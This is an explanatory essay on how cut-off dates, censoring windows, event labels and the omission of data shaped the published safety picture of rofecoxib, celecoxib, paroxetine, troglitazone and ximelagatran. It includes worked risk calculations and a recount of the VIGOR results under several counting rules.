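VIGOR's cut-off date for heart events was earlier than its cut-off date for ulcers and other stomach events. Accounts of the gap differ. The journal's editors put the heart date at 10 February 2000, five weeks before the trial ended. PharmaTimes' *Merck defends VIGOR trial publication* (2006) gives 20 February. Thomas Schnitzer, one of VIGOR's investigators, remembered a gap of "two weeks or so" in an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). Three patients on rofecoxib and none on naproxen had heart attacks after the cut-off for heart events.

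Five years later, the editors gave both counts in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). They warned readers that the omission had made some of the paper's calculations and conclusions incorrect. They also reported heart attacks separately for patients with and without a medical history for which doctors recommend daily aspirin.

| Patients | Early count, rofecoxib and naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) | Full count, rofecoxib and naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
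|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 and 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20 and 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Aspirin recommended | 8 and 0 | infinite (1.65 upwards) | 8 and 0 | infinite (1.66 upwards) |
| Aspirin not recommended | 9 and 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12 and 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

For all patients together, the three heart attacks made little difference. Schnitzer argued that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same, and given the width of the confidence intervals he was right. The heart attack rate on rofecoxib was also similar in the missing weeks, at 0.78 per 100 patient-years against 0.73 before them, based on the editors' estimates of exposure.

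The omission mattered more for the paper's claim about which patients were at risk. The paper had reported that heart attack risk differed between patients who should have been on aspirin, about 4% of the total, and everyone else. In HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman said the three cases undermined the conclusion "that only people at high risk were at risk". All three patients were in the other 96%. With them included, rofecoxib patients in that group had about 3 more heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years than naproxen patients.

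The full count does not prove harm in the 96%, because its interval still includes 1. But the claim that the two groups differed was weak even on the early count. Suppose rofecoxib multiplied the risk by the same factor in both groups. Of the 21 heart attacks in the early count, 17 were on rofecoxib, and the chance that all 8 in the aspirin group would be among those 17 is:

C(17, 8) / C(21, 8) = 24,310 / 203,490 = 12%

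With the three extra cases, the same calculation gives 17%. Neither figure is good evidence that the drug affected the two groups differently. The early count also gave a relative risk of 2.25 in patients with no reason to take aspirin. The interval around that estimate includes 1, but this doesn't show that the drug carried no added risk for them.

The excess was clearer when the FDA's statistical reviewer used a wider count, of all confirmed thrombotic events, in the 96% of patients without a reason to take aspirin. Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* gives a relative risk of 1.89, with an interval from 1.03 to 3.45. The review of VIGOR ran from June to December 2000, so the regulator could see this excess at about the time the paper came out.

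Merck said it left out the three heart attacks because they happened after the cut-off date it had specified in advance. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the company added that it had told the FDA about them in 2000 and mentioned them in news releases. In a reply in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a page of letters to a medical journal, Merck also pointed out that it had presented them at the FDA's public hearing in February 2001. These are fair points against the charge that Merck hid the cases from everyone.

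Fixing the closing date in advance is also good practice, because a sponsor who can choose it after seeing the data can pick one that favours its drug. Schnitzer said that VIGOR's data and safety monitoring board chose the date and did not tell the investigators. But he also said that the board decided during the trial that it needed to look at heart events, which weakens this defence somewhat. Such boards can see results split by arm, so a date they choose midway protects less well against bias than one in the original protocol. Nobody has shown that the board chose the date to make rofecoxib look safer.

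The authors could also have reported both counts under the rule. A memorandum of 5 July 2000, which came to light through a lawsuit, showed the editors that at least two authors knew of the three heart attacks at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. The editors had learned of the cases in 2001 but had assumed they came too late for the paper. According to Schnitzer, the investigators outside Merck did not hear of the heart attacks until six months after the paper appeared.

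A second dispute, over a deletion from the manuscript, remains open. Curfman and colleagues found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted heart data two days before Merck's team first submitted the paper. Schnitzer said the deleted table was empty. The authors maintained that the three cases would not have changed their conclusions. The editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that the paper should have given stomach and heart events roughly equal space, whatever the cut-off date.

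### CLASS and the six-month report

A cut-off date can also make a drug look better than it is if counting stops while the drug is ahead. CLASS combined two trials comparing celecoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor like rofecoxib, with the older painkillers diclofenac and ibuprofen. Its main outcome was complicated ulcers, the kind that put patients in hospital. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Fendrick and Greenberg, 2009) gives rates of 0.7% on celecoxib and 1.5% on the older drugs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Celecoxib did significantly better on a broader count of ulcers among the 80% of patients not taking low-dose aspirin.

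The published paper covered six months of treatment, although longer-term data already existed when it appeared. With the later months included, celecoxib's advantage on complicated ulcers largely disappeared. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* calls the six-month data misleading. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) lists the choice of which time points to report as a form of selective reporting.

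Late comparisons in long painkiller trials are less reliable than early ones because many patients drop out, and those who remain may be the ones who tolerate the drug well. That is a reason to present the six-month result beside the longer one and explain why the authors trust it more, but it does not justify leaving the longer result out, especially for a drug that people with arthritis may take for years.

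### Censoring in APPROVe

Censoring means no longer counting a patient's events after some point, usually because the patient has left the trial or stopped treatment. APPROVe, the placebo-controlled trial that led Merck to withdraw rofecoxib, at first followed patients only while they took the tablets and for 14 days afterwards, according to *Lancet*, a Health Imaging news report on the later follow-up. A heart attack three weeks after a patient stopped rofecoxib would not have counted.

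A short window makes sense if the danger ends when the drug leaves the body. Events long after the last tablet would then be unrelated to treatment, and adding them to both arms would pull the relative risk towards 1 and hide a real harm. If the drug does lasting damage, the same window excludes later events that would show it.

The window can also bias the count if patients stop the drug because of early symptoms of the harm. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because leaving the trial is then related to the patient's risk. Li raised the problem for ulcers in VIGOR, where more patients on naproxen than on rofecoxib quit with stomach complaints, which may have made naproxen look safer for the stomach than it was. For the heart, the imbalance went the other way, with 28 patients on rofecoxib stopping because of high blood pressure, against 6 on naproxen, and 25 stopping because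 of swelling from fluid, against 13. If some of these patients were on their way to a heart attack, a rule that stops counting soon after the last dose would miss those heart attacks.

#### The claim about the first 18 months

The first report of APPROVe, in 2005, stated that the added risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment, and that event rates in the two arms were similar until then. Merck had made the same point to the FDA's advisers in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*. The claim mattered to patients and courts because most people who took rofecoxib had taken it for less than 18 months.

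The trial had too few events to show that the added risk began only after 18 months. There were 72 confirmed thrombotic events over three years, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. If 30 of them happened in the first 18 months and rofecoxib raised the risk by half from the first day, each of those 30 would have a 60% chance of falling in the rofecoxib arm. Rofecoxib would still have no more events than placebo about 18% of the time. Similar early rates are therefore weak evidence that the drug added no early risk.

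To claim that a drug's effect changes over time, researchers need to test whether the ratio of the event rates changes. Finding a significant difference in the later period but not in the earlier one isn't enough. NEJM Clinician (2006) reported that the journal's 2006 correction to the APPROVe paper acknowledged a misstatement about the test used to study risk over time. The journal's statistical consultant concluded separately that nobody could infer from the data that a course shorter than 18 months was safe.

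VIGOR had already made it hard to believe that rofecoxib was safe for the first 18 months. No patient in the trial took the drug for more than 13 months, so the claim could hold only if naproxen had prevented enough heart attacks to explain the whole difference between the groups.

Another trial, VICTOR, gave 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo to patients who had had bowel cancer surgically removed. The trial ended early when Merck withdrew the drug, and the median time on treatment was 7.4 months. Of the 23 confirmed thrombotic events during treatment or within 14 days after it, 16 were in the rofecoxib group. The relative risk was 2.66, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 6.86. This suggests harm well before 18 months, although there were few events and the interval almost reaches 1.

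#### What happened after patients stopped

The APPROVe investigators tried to trace the patients for a year after they had stopped treatment, and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from related causes. The risk over the whole period was 79% higher in the rofecoxib arm. In a summary quoted in MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, the investigators wrote that small numbers prevented detailed conclusions about when the risk began and ended, but that the data fitted an early rise in risk that persisted for about a year after three years of treatment.

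In APPROVe, the longer follow-up gave almost the same overall result as the 14-day window, so censoring did not hide the harm. It did affect when the harm appeared to start and end. Doctors who relied on the first report would have told patients that the danger began at 18 months and perhaps that it ended with the last tablet, but the fuller data support neither statement.

Censoring made a larger difference to Merck's reassuring data from its memory-loss trials, where the final relative risk was 1.01 for events during treatment or soon after it. In one of these trials, patients who had taken rofecoxib had about twice the rate of cardiovascular events after they stopped as those who had taken placebo (relative risk 2.01, interval 1.05 to 3.82). Records of these later events were probably incomplete, because the trial had no rigorous plan for following patients off the drug, many dropped out,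 and all had impaired memory. But the result still weakens the best evidence that Merck had in 2001 for rofecoxib's safety.

Deaths in the memory-loss trials raise the same problem. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they kept taking the drug, so stopping treatment cannot remove a death from the count. McGauran and colleagues describe work by Psaty and Kronmal, who read Merck's internal documents after litigation released them. In April 2001, Merck's own pooled intention-to-treat analysis of two of the trials showed a significant increase in deaths on rofecoxib. The published papers listed deaths but did not test the difference statistically, and concluded that patients tolerated the drug well. According to Psaty and Kronmal, Merck did not give the analysis to the FDA or publish it promptly.

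### Event labels and Study 329

Doctors in a trial describe what happened to a patient in their own words, and the sponsor translates those descriptions into standard terms so that it can count the events. The translation can lose the one feature of an event that a later reader needs.

Study 329 is the best-known example. It compared paroxetine, an antidepressant from the company now called GSK, with an older antidepressant and a placebo in adolescents with depression. The 2001 paper put suicidal thoughts and acts under the heading "emotional lability", which a doctor could easily read as moodiness. The company's full report on the trial listed more such events on paroxetine than the paper did, and a 2015 reanalysis of the trial's records by independent researchers found still more. Each arm had fewer than 100 patients, so relabelling a handful of events could change how safe the drug looked.

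Readers in 2001 also had little else to check the paper against. McGauran and colleagues report that GSK had run at least five trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents but had published only one. The others showed no benefit and suggested a possible increase in suicidal behaviour. New York's attorney general sued the company for concealing these results, and in the settlement GSK agreed to publish summaries of its later trials online. McGauran and colleagues also describe a review by Whittington and colleagues, which pooled published and unpublished trials in children of antidepressants in the same class as paroxetine. Some of these drugs looked worthwhile on the published data alone, but when the unpublished data were included, the balance of benefit and risk looked unfavourable for every drug in the review except fluoxetine.

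Even accurate labels can hide a signal if there are too many of them. Suppose that in a trial with two equal arms, 12 patients on the drug and 3 on placebo harm themselves. If the drug had no effect, the chance of 12 or more of the 15 being on the drug would be 1.8%. Now suppose the sponsor spreads the same events over four labels, such as "overdose", "laceration", "agitation" and "emotional disturbance", with 3 drug patients under each and at most 1 placebo patient. For a label with 4 patients, the chance of 3 or more being on the drug would be 31% if the drug had no effect, so no line in the table would stand out.

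Labelling a death requires a judgement about its cause, and readers can't check that judgement if the paper leaves the death out. ADVANTAGE was a 12-week trial in which Merck compared rofecoxib with naproxen in over 5,500 patients with osteoarthritis. Its published paper omitted some patients' deaths, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on industry-sponsored ghostwriting. The paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck wrote the first draft and sent it to him to edit. When a reporter asked him about one woman's death, which people at Merck had debated internally, he said he had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

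### Recounting under every defensible rule

Reasonable people could choose different closing dates, follow-up windows and event labels. A practical check is to repeat the count under every rule that someone could have defended before seeing the results. An evaluator can do the same by scoring an AI model's test runs under several rules. The table below repeats the count for VIGOR, using figures from Li and, for heart attacks, from Curfman and colleagues.

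| What the count includes | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events of any kind | 378 | 315 | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |
| Serious cardiovascular events, in the investigators' opinion | 111 | 50 | 2.22 (about 1.6 to 3.1) |
| Suspected thrombotic events | 64 | 32 | 2.00 (1.32 to 3.03) |
| Thrombotic events confirmed by outside specialists | 45 | 19 | 2.37 (1.39 to 4.06) |
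| Cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes | 35 | 18 | 1.96 (1.10 to 3.45) |
| Heart attacks, early closing date | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Heart attacks, full count | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |

Li does not give an interval for the 111 and 50 patients, so that interval comes from the usual logarithmic formula. The counts overlap because a heart attack is also counted in every row above its own, so the seven results above 1 are not seven separate confirmations. They do show that the excess on rofecoxib remains whichever of these labels or closing dates is used. The top row counts all serious adverse events, so it needs no judgement about which organ an event belongs to. It includes stomach bleeds, which rofecoxib made less common, and patients on rofecoxib still had more serious adverse events overall.

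Quoting only one figure is selective, whether a critic picks the fivefold figure, the most alarming row, or a sponsor picks the 1.96, one of the mildest. The recount also can't settle the cause, because every row compares rofecoxib with naproxen, and a protective effect of naproxen would raise the ratio under any counting rule.

A claim that holds under one counting rule and fails under another should carry less weight. Rofecoxib's harm in APPROVe held up when investigators extended the follow-up, but the claim that the drug was safe for the first 18 months did not. In Study 329, the number of suicidal events on paroxetine differed from one document to another.

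Researchers can recount events under a different rule only if someone recorded them. In VIGOR, the three late heart attacks were in Merck's files, and adding them took a few lines of arithmetic. In APPROVe, the investigators had to find former patients and ask what had happened to them after follow-up ended. A sponsor can avoid that problem by recording serious events in every patient until the planned end of the trial, including patients who stop the drug early. Analysts can then apply a 14-day window or any other rule to the same data.

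## The "mild and reversible" explanation: troglitazone and liver enzymes

Troglitazone was a pill for type 2 diabetes that the American company Warner-Lambert sold as Rezulin. It was the first of the thiazolidinediones, a class of drugs that help the body respond to its own insulin. The FDA approved it on 29 January 1997. Warner-Lambert withdrew it on 21 March 2000, by which time the FDA had linked it to 63 deaths from liver failure.

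Warner-Lambert had tested troglitazone against placebo, so when more patients on the drug had raised liver enzymes, it could not argue that the comparator was protective, as Merck could with naproxen in VIGOR. It maintained that the rises were uncommon and went away. They did go away in most of the patients, and with many other drugs nothing worse happens. But a drug can cause a harmless rise in most of the people who react to it and destroy the liver in a few, so recoveries are weak evidence about how many other patients will not recover.

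### What a raised ALT shows

Alanine aminotransferase (ALT) is an enzyme in liver cells that leaks into the blood when the cells are damaged. Doctors express the amount as a multiple of the upper limit of normal, about 40 units per litre. They can't tell from a raised ALT alone what caused the damage, since viral hepatitis, alcohol and a fatty liver can all raise it, or whether the damage will continue. In hepatitis B trials, some doctors took a rise in ALT as a sign that the treatment was working.

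ALT is also a poor measure of liver function. Bilirubin, a yellow waste product of old red blood cells, is a better one because a healthy liver removes it from the blood. *Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins*, a safety review with an appendix on drug-caused liver injury, explains that the liver can excrete far more bilirubin than it normally has to. Bilirubin therefore builds up only after extensive damage to liver cells. High levels cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes.

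### The case for a harmless rise

With many drugs, ALT rises in some patients during the first months and then returns to normal while they keep taking the drug. Liver specialists call this adaptation. For example, a small share of patients on statins, which lower cholesterol, have raised ALT. It usually returns to normal without any change in treatment, and liver failure is very rare.

A malaria treatment, pyronaridine-artesunate, offers a more direct test, because some patients took it again for a later bout. If the first course had left lasting damage or primed the liver to react, patients should have done worse on the second. *Hepatic safety of repeated treatment with pyronaridine‐artesunate versus artemether–lumefantrine*, an analysis of trial data from Bobo-Dioulasso in Burkina Faso, found significantly fewer extreme liver results on retreatment. One three-year-old girl had both high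 ALT and high bilirubin after her first course, though no outward sign of liver injury. Her results were normal after 21 days, and when the investigators mistakenly treated her again four months later, she had no further significant liver problem. If the rules normally kept children like her out of the retreatment group, some of the overall improvement came from leaving out the patients who had reacted worst.

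Regulators accept the general point. In training slides for clinical investigators, Avigan (2018) of the FDA wrote that a higher rate of raised ALT on a drug than on placebo has low specificity for serious liver injury. Many drugs that raise ALT never cause liver failure, and a company that abandoned all of them would lose useful medicines.

Troglitazone seemed to fit this pattern. According to LiverTox, a US government database on drugs and the liver, most patients whose ALT rose above three times normal had no symptoms, and the rise often resolved even though they kept taking the drug. Someone who knew only this in 1996 could reasonably have expected troglitazone to affect the liver much as statins do.

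### What the trials found before approval

Warner-Lambert's North American trials gave troglitazone to 2,510 patients and placebo to 475. The figures below come from the drug's later label, reprinted as *Warnings from new Rezulin package liner*, and from studies that LiverTox (2018) summarises.

| Finding | Troglitazone (2,510 patients) | Placebo (475 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| ALT above 3 times normal | 48 (1.9%) | 3 (0.6%) |
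| ALT above 10 times normal | 12 (0.5%) | 0 |
| ALT above 30 times normal | 5 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Taken off treatment | 20 | 1 |
| Jaundice | 2 | none reported |

Accounts of these trials differ slightly. According to the launch label, 2.2% of patients had liver enzymes above three times normal, and both jaundiced patients had liver biopsies consistent with a drug reaction. According to the later label, only one of them had a biopsy, and the other biopsy came from a patient without jaundice. In both accounts, two biopsies were consistent with a drug reaction.

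The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The relative risk is 3.0, but with only three cases on placebo, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 0.95 to 9.7. All 12 patients above ten times normal were on troglitazone, but this is also weak evidence of a difference from placebo, because about five times as many people took the drug. If the drug had no effect, the chance that all 12 would be on it is (2,510 / 2,985)^12, or about 12%.

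The jaundice is far harder to attribute to chance. FDA reviewers later estimated that about one person per million in the general population has acute liver failure each year. If one in ten people with severe liver-cell injury and jaundice goes on to liver failure, about ten people per million should have such an injury each year. Even if every trial patient had taken troglitazone for a full year, the expected number of cases would be 0.025, and the chance of two or more would be about 3 in 10,000. If the background rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be under 3%. The two jaundice cases were therefore stronger evidence against the drug than the 48 enzyme elevations.

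The claim that the injuries were reversible also needs care. Doctors in the trials took 20 patients off the drug, and ALT typically returned to normal within two months. That shows the injury can heal once treatment ends, but not that the same patients would have recovered on treatment, which is what adaptation means. Sidney Wolfe made this point to an FDA advisory committee in March 1999, in *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)*, on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen. He argued that close monitoring in the trials caught the patients with the highest readings and doctors stopped the drug at once, whereas in ordinary practice many such patients would have kept taking it.

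### Hy's law and its arithmetic

Hyman Zimmerman, an American liver specialist, observed that when a drug injures liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, between 10% and 50% of patients die of liver failure. Hy's law uses the lower figure to predict that a drug that causes such cases in a trial will probably cause fatal injury, or injury that requires a transplant, at about one tenth the rate of those cases. Zimmerman's textbook first appeared in 1978, long before troglitazone, but the FDA issued its final guidance on the subject, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), only after the drug had left the market.

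Under the criteria Avigan lists, ALT or a related enzyme, AST, must be above three times normal, which shows injury to liver cells, and total bilirubin must be above twice normal, which shows that the liver is losing function. A third enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, must be below twice normal, because a high level suggests a blocked bile duct. Doctors must also exclude other causes, such as viral or alcoholic hepatitis. A rise in bilirubin that comes before the rise in ALT doesn't count.

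The malaria patient shows why other causes must be excluded, since malaria destroys red blood cells and can raise bilirubin on its own. A single case may mislead. According to the catechin review, drugs that later proved dangerous always had a larger excess of milder ALT rises in addition to their few Hy's law cases. Troglitazone had both the Hy's law cases and the excess of milder rises.

The calculation for troglitazone takes two steps:

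2 / 2,510 = 1 in 1,255 patients with jaundice

1 / 1,255 × 1 / 10 = about 1 in 12,500 patients with liver failure

At that rate, every million patients would include about 80 with liver failure. The estimate is rough because it rests on two observed cases. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is 0.24 to 7.2 cases per 2,510 patients, which puts the forecast between about 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 104,000. If the fatal share were 50%, the top of Zimmerman's range, the central forecast would be 1 in 2,500. A cautious reader in 1996 couldn't have predicted the number of deaths to within a factor of ten. But the most likely figure was high enough to matter for a drug that people might take for decades, when other pills for the same disease were available.

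Warner-Lambert executives later defended the absence of monitoring advice by saying that no patient in the original trials had suffered liver failure. The next table shows how reassuring that result should have been, using the Poisson formula, in which the chance of seeing no cases is e^(−expected number).

| True risk of liver failure | Expected cases in 2,510 patients | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
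| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 12,500 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,800 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A trial programme of this size would probably have had no cases of liver failure whether the true risk was 1 in 100,000 or eight times higher, so their absence favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The recovery of both jaundiced patients is equally weak evidence, because if one in ten such patients dies, there is still an 81% chance that both survive.

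Paul Watkins, who published the trials' liver findings in 1998 with Randall Whitcomb of Warner-Lambert, later said the trials were too small to show the true risk. The UNC Eshelman School of Pharmacy quotes him in an account of a computer model he helped develop. In the model, troglitazone makes bile acids build up in the livers of a few susceptible people but does not affect rats in the same way, because their bile acids differ. This would explain why animal tests gave no warning. Watkins was right that the trials could not count liver failures directly. Hy's law is useful in such trials because the cases that precede liver failure are about ten times more common than liver failure itself.

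### What the advisers heard

John Gueriguian was the first FDA doctor to review troglitazone. In August 1996 he told colleagues that it offered very little advantage over existing diabetes drugs, and that autumn he recommended rejecting it, citing possible harm to the liver and heart. The Los Angeles Times' *The Rise and Fall of the Killer Drug Rezulin* (2000) reported that Warner-Lambert complained about his intemperate language. On 4 November a senior official, Murray Lumpkin, removed him from the evaluation, and the agency purged his review from its files.

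The FDA's outside advisers met on 11 December 1996 and voted unanimously for approval. Nobody had told them of Gueriguian's opposition. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), agency officials also did not tell them that 11 trial patients had come off the drug with potentially life-threatening liver toxicity. California Healthline's *REZULIN* reported that one adviser, Jose Cara, later said such data would have made the panel more cautious.

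Whitcomb told the advisers that liver injury on troglitazone was "comparable" to that on placebo. The company's briefing papers made a similar claim, but Wolfe noted that the papers covered only some of the trials. California Healthline's *FDA ‘Collaborated’ with Warner-Lambert on Rezulin, the LA Times Reports* adds that the company drafted a label advising a check-up after three months and monitoring every six months after that, but dropped the advice before the meeting. Asked under oath years later about the rates of 2.2% on troglitazone and 0.6% on placebo, Whitcomb said he didn't think the numbers were "all that different".

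The wide confidence interval gives this answer some support, because the trials had not firmly established a difference in how often ALT rose above three times normal. But a wide interval doesn't show that two rates are comparable, and counting patients above that threshold also obscured the most serious cases. In one trial of troglitazone in people taking insulin, summarised by LiverTox, ALT rose above three times normal at similar rates in all three groups (2 of 116 patients on a low dose, 3 of 116 on a higher dose and 3 of 118 on placebo). Yet one patient on the higher dose had jaundice and an ALT above ten times normal, and a table of patients above the threshold would have counted that person the same as someone with a brief, symptomless rise.

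The label at launch in March 1997 disclosed the raised enzymes, the 20 withdrawals and the two cases of jaundice. A doctor who knew Hy's law could have used those figures to estimate the risk of liver failure. The label didn't advise any liver tests.

### Deaths and the argument for monitoring

On 10 October 1997, two Warner-Lambert executives told Robert Misbin, an FDA diabetes specialist who had supported troglitazone's approval, that patients were dying of liver failure. The next month Misbin warned his supervisors that, without close monitoring, as many as 2,000 people taking the drug could suffer serious liver injury, according to an article that Healthy Skepticism reprinted.

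British officials were looking at 135 reports of serious liver toxicity, 110 from the United States and 25 from Japan, and six deaths. In an e-mail of 26 November, Lumpkin explained that the officials had become more worried because deaths and serious injuries mainly affected people who had taken troglitazone for more than three months. The risk to these patients was much greater than the risk calculated for everyone who had tried the drug. If half the patients stopped within three months, for example, the risk to those who continued would be twice the overall figure. Glaxo Wellcome, which had launched troglitazone in Britain that October, withdrew it on 1 December.

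In the United States, the FDA and Warner-Lambert chose blood tests instead. The agency predicted that few if any patients would suffer permanent damage if they stopped the drug when a test detected injury. This was the "mild and reversible" explanation with a new condition, that doctors catch the injury early. According to the Los Angeles Times' chronology, the testing advice became stricter three times.

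| Date | Liver tests advised in the first year | Deaths from liver failure confirmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 1997 | Within two months, then every three months | 4 |
| 1 December 1997 | Monthly for six months, then every two months | 4 |
| 28 July 1998 | Monthly for eight months, then every two months | 21 |
| 16 June 1999 | Monthly all year, then quarterly | 35 |

Monitoring could protect patients only if doctors ordered the tests. David Graham, the FDA researcher behind the California study of rofecoxib, and colleagues used a health database to check whether they did, and published the results in 2001. Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001) reports that the share of patients who had any liver test before starting treatment rose from 15% to 45% over the successive warnings. In the last period, 33% had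 a follow-up test after one month and 13% after five months. Fewer than 5% had all the tests that the label called for. Wolfe found much the same at one teaching hospital, where 21 patients had been on the drug for at least six months since the second warning. None of them had all seven tests that the label advised for that time. The average was two, and six patients had none.

The injury also had to develop slowly enough for a monthly test to catch it. Sometimes it did, as in a fatal case that Misbin described, where ALT climbed from 89 to 933 units between weeks 57 and 90. But Wolfe described a 45-year-old policeman whose tests were normal beforehand and who was in hospital with acute liver failure within a week of starting treatment. The FDA's final report on the drug, which Graham drafted in December 2000, concluded that liver injury could become irreversible within a month of a normal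 test result.

Suppose stopping the drug would still help for ten days after the first clear rise in ALT, before the damage becomes irreversible. A test every 30 days will fall within those ten days one time in three. If only 13% of patients have the test that month, testing will catch about 4% of these injuries.

The deaths of closely monitored patients were the most direct evidence against the "mild and reversible" explanation. Audrey LaRue Jones, a 55-year-old teacher, took troglitazone in a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) trial that tested whether it could prevent diabetes. She had regular liver tests but died of liver failure on 17 May 1998. She did not have diabetes, so it was an unlikely cause of her death. The NIH removed the drug from the trial within three weeks. Two patients in Warner-Lambert's own trials, Rosa Delia Valenzuela and Adrian Seay, also died despite monitoring.

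About 580 people were taking troglitazone in the trial that Jones had joined. If the risk of liver failure was 1 in 100,000, as a company spokesman had said, the chance of at least one case among them was about 0.6%. If the risk was 1 in 1,800, the chance was 28%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 48 in favour of the higher risk. The ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because people noticed this trial only after the death, and other trials without a death would be evidence for the lower risk.

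Howard Foyt, a research director at Warner-Lambert, said in *Warning — proceed with caution*, an article for diabetes clinicians, that liver disease was not a problem from the company's perspective and that the new label had taken care of it. At the March 1999 advisory meeting, company representatives attributed many of the liver failures to patients' existing illnesses. The panel voted 11 to 1 to keep troglitazone on the market.

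### Did monitoring reduce the harm?

The best published defence of monitoring came from Faich and Moseley in 2001. They counted 83 cases of severe liver disease reported to the FDA over 1.6 million person-years of use, or about 1 per 20,000 person-years. Reports had fallen over time, which they took as evidence that ALT testing worked. Testing could reasonably be expected to have this effect, since fewer patients should reach liver failure if doctors catch more injuries early.

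However, reports can also fall when a drug has not become safer. Doctors tend to report a new drug's side effects most eagerly in its first years, so Graham's final report warned against citing the decline. The testing study also weakens the argument, because fewer than one patient in twenty received all the recommended tests, and testing that rare is unlikely to have caused a large drop. Partial testing could still have prevented some cases, and the data do not rule out a modest benefit.

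Comparing liver failure rates in patients who had the tests and similar patients who did not would have given better evidence. The nearest substitute is the rate in clinical trials after approval, where investigators monitored patients far more closely than ordinary doctors did. The FDA's final report found between 1,200 and 17,000 cases of liver failure per million person-years across three such trials. These rates are uncertain because there were few cases, but even the lowest was higher than the agency's estimate for patients in general.

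### How common was liver failure?

The published estimates differ by a factor of 100.

| Source | Rate of liver failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warner-Lambert spokesman | 1 in 100,000 patients | Not stated |
| Faich and Moseley, 2001 | 1 in 20,000 person-years | 83 cases reported to the FDA |
| Hy's law | 1 in 12,500 patients | Two jaundice cases before approval |
| Wolfe, 1999 | 1 in 2,500 patients | Assumes that a fifth of patients with ALT above 20 times normal progress to liver failure |
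| Graham, March 1999 | 1 in 1,800 patients | Estimated 430 or more cases |
| FDA final report, December 2000 | About 1 in 1,000 person-years | Reports and usage data, corrected for missing reports |

Most of the gap between Graham's and Faich's estimates comes from Graham's correction for underreporting. Doctors report side effects to the FDA voluntarily, and Graham estimated that at most a tenth of the liver failures reached the agency. The FDA had verified 43 cases by March 1999, California Healthline reported, and ten times that is the 430 in his estimate. Applying the same correction to Faich and Moseley's 83 cases gives 830, or about 1 case per 1,900 person-years.

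Nobody measured the true share for troglitazone. Publicity about the deaths may have prompted doctors to report more than usual, which would make Graham's correction too large. Evidence that doesn't depend on voluntary reports still suggests a substantial risk. A group of US hospitals that studies acute liver failure attributed three of the cases it had admitted, or 5%, to troglitazone.

Hy's law would have given a useful forecast in 1996. Doctors had prescribed troglitazone to more than a million people by the end of 1998, which at 1 in 12,500 implies at least 80 liver failures. By March 2000 the FDA had linked 90 liver failures to the drug, including the 63 deaths and seven transplants that patients survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Diabetes Drug Rezulin Pulled Off the Market* (2000). The close match is partly luck, because the reports must have missed some cases and more people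 had taken the drug by then. If Graham was right about reporting, the forecast was several times too low, but even then it was closer to the true rate than 1 in 100,000.

The FDA finally asked Warner-Lambert to withdraw troglitazone when two newer drugs of the same class, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, offered the same benefits with less danger to the liver. The company blamed sensational media reports, which it said had left doctors and patients unable to make well-informed decisions.

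### Ximelagatran

AstraZeneca's ximelagatran (Exanta), a pill to prevent blood clots, reached the FDA with a much larger liver signal and much better data than troglitazone. Public Citizen's *Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)* reports that among patients who took it for more than 35 days, ALT rose above three times normal in 7.6%, against 1.1% on comparator treatments (relative risk 7.0, interval 5.45 to 8.99). The rises usually came between the first and sixth months and usually went back to normal even when patients kept taking the drug. Ximelagatran was a more convincing example of adaptation than troglitazone had been.

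But 37 patients on ximelagatran (0.53%) had both ALT above three times normal and bilirubin above twice normal, compared with five on comparators. A tenth of the ximelagatran rate gives a forecast of about 1 in 1,900. If the comparator group was about the same size, subtracting its five cases as background lowers the forecast to about 1 in 2,200. Chance could shift this forecast much less than the one for troglitazone, because it is based on 37 cases instead of two.

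An FDA advisory committee considered ximelagatran on 10 September 2004. Healio (2004) reported that the committee was concerned about a liver failure risk of about 1 in 2,000, in line with the Hy's law calculation. Steven Nissen, the committee's lead reviewer, called that too high and said the injury was difficult to predict and almost certainly due to the drug. AstraZeneca had tested the drug in over 30,000 patients and had already won approval in Europe, but the committee voted 11 to 1 and 10 to 1 against its two proposed long-term uses, according to BioCentury's *Exanta strikes out* (2004). The Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca Exanta Liver Toxicity Outweighs Benefit* reported that committee members thought the company's risk management plan was inadequate to prevent severe liver injury. The FDA refused approval that October.

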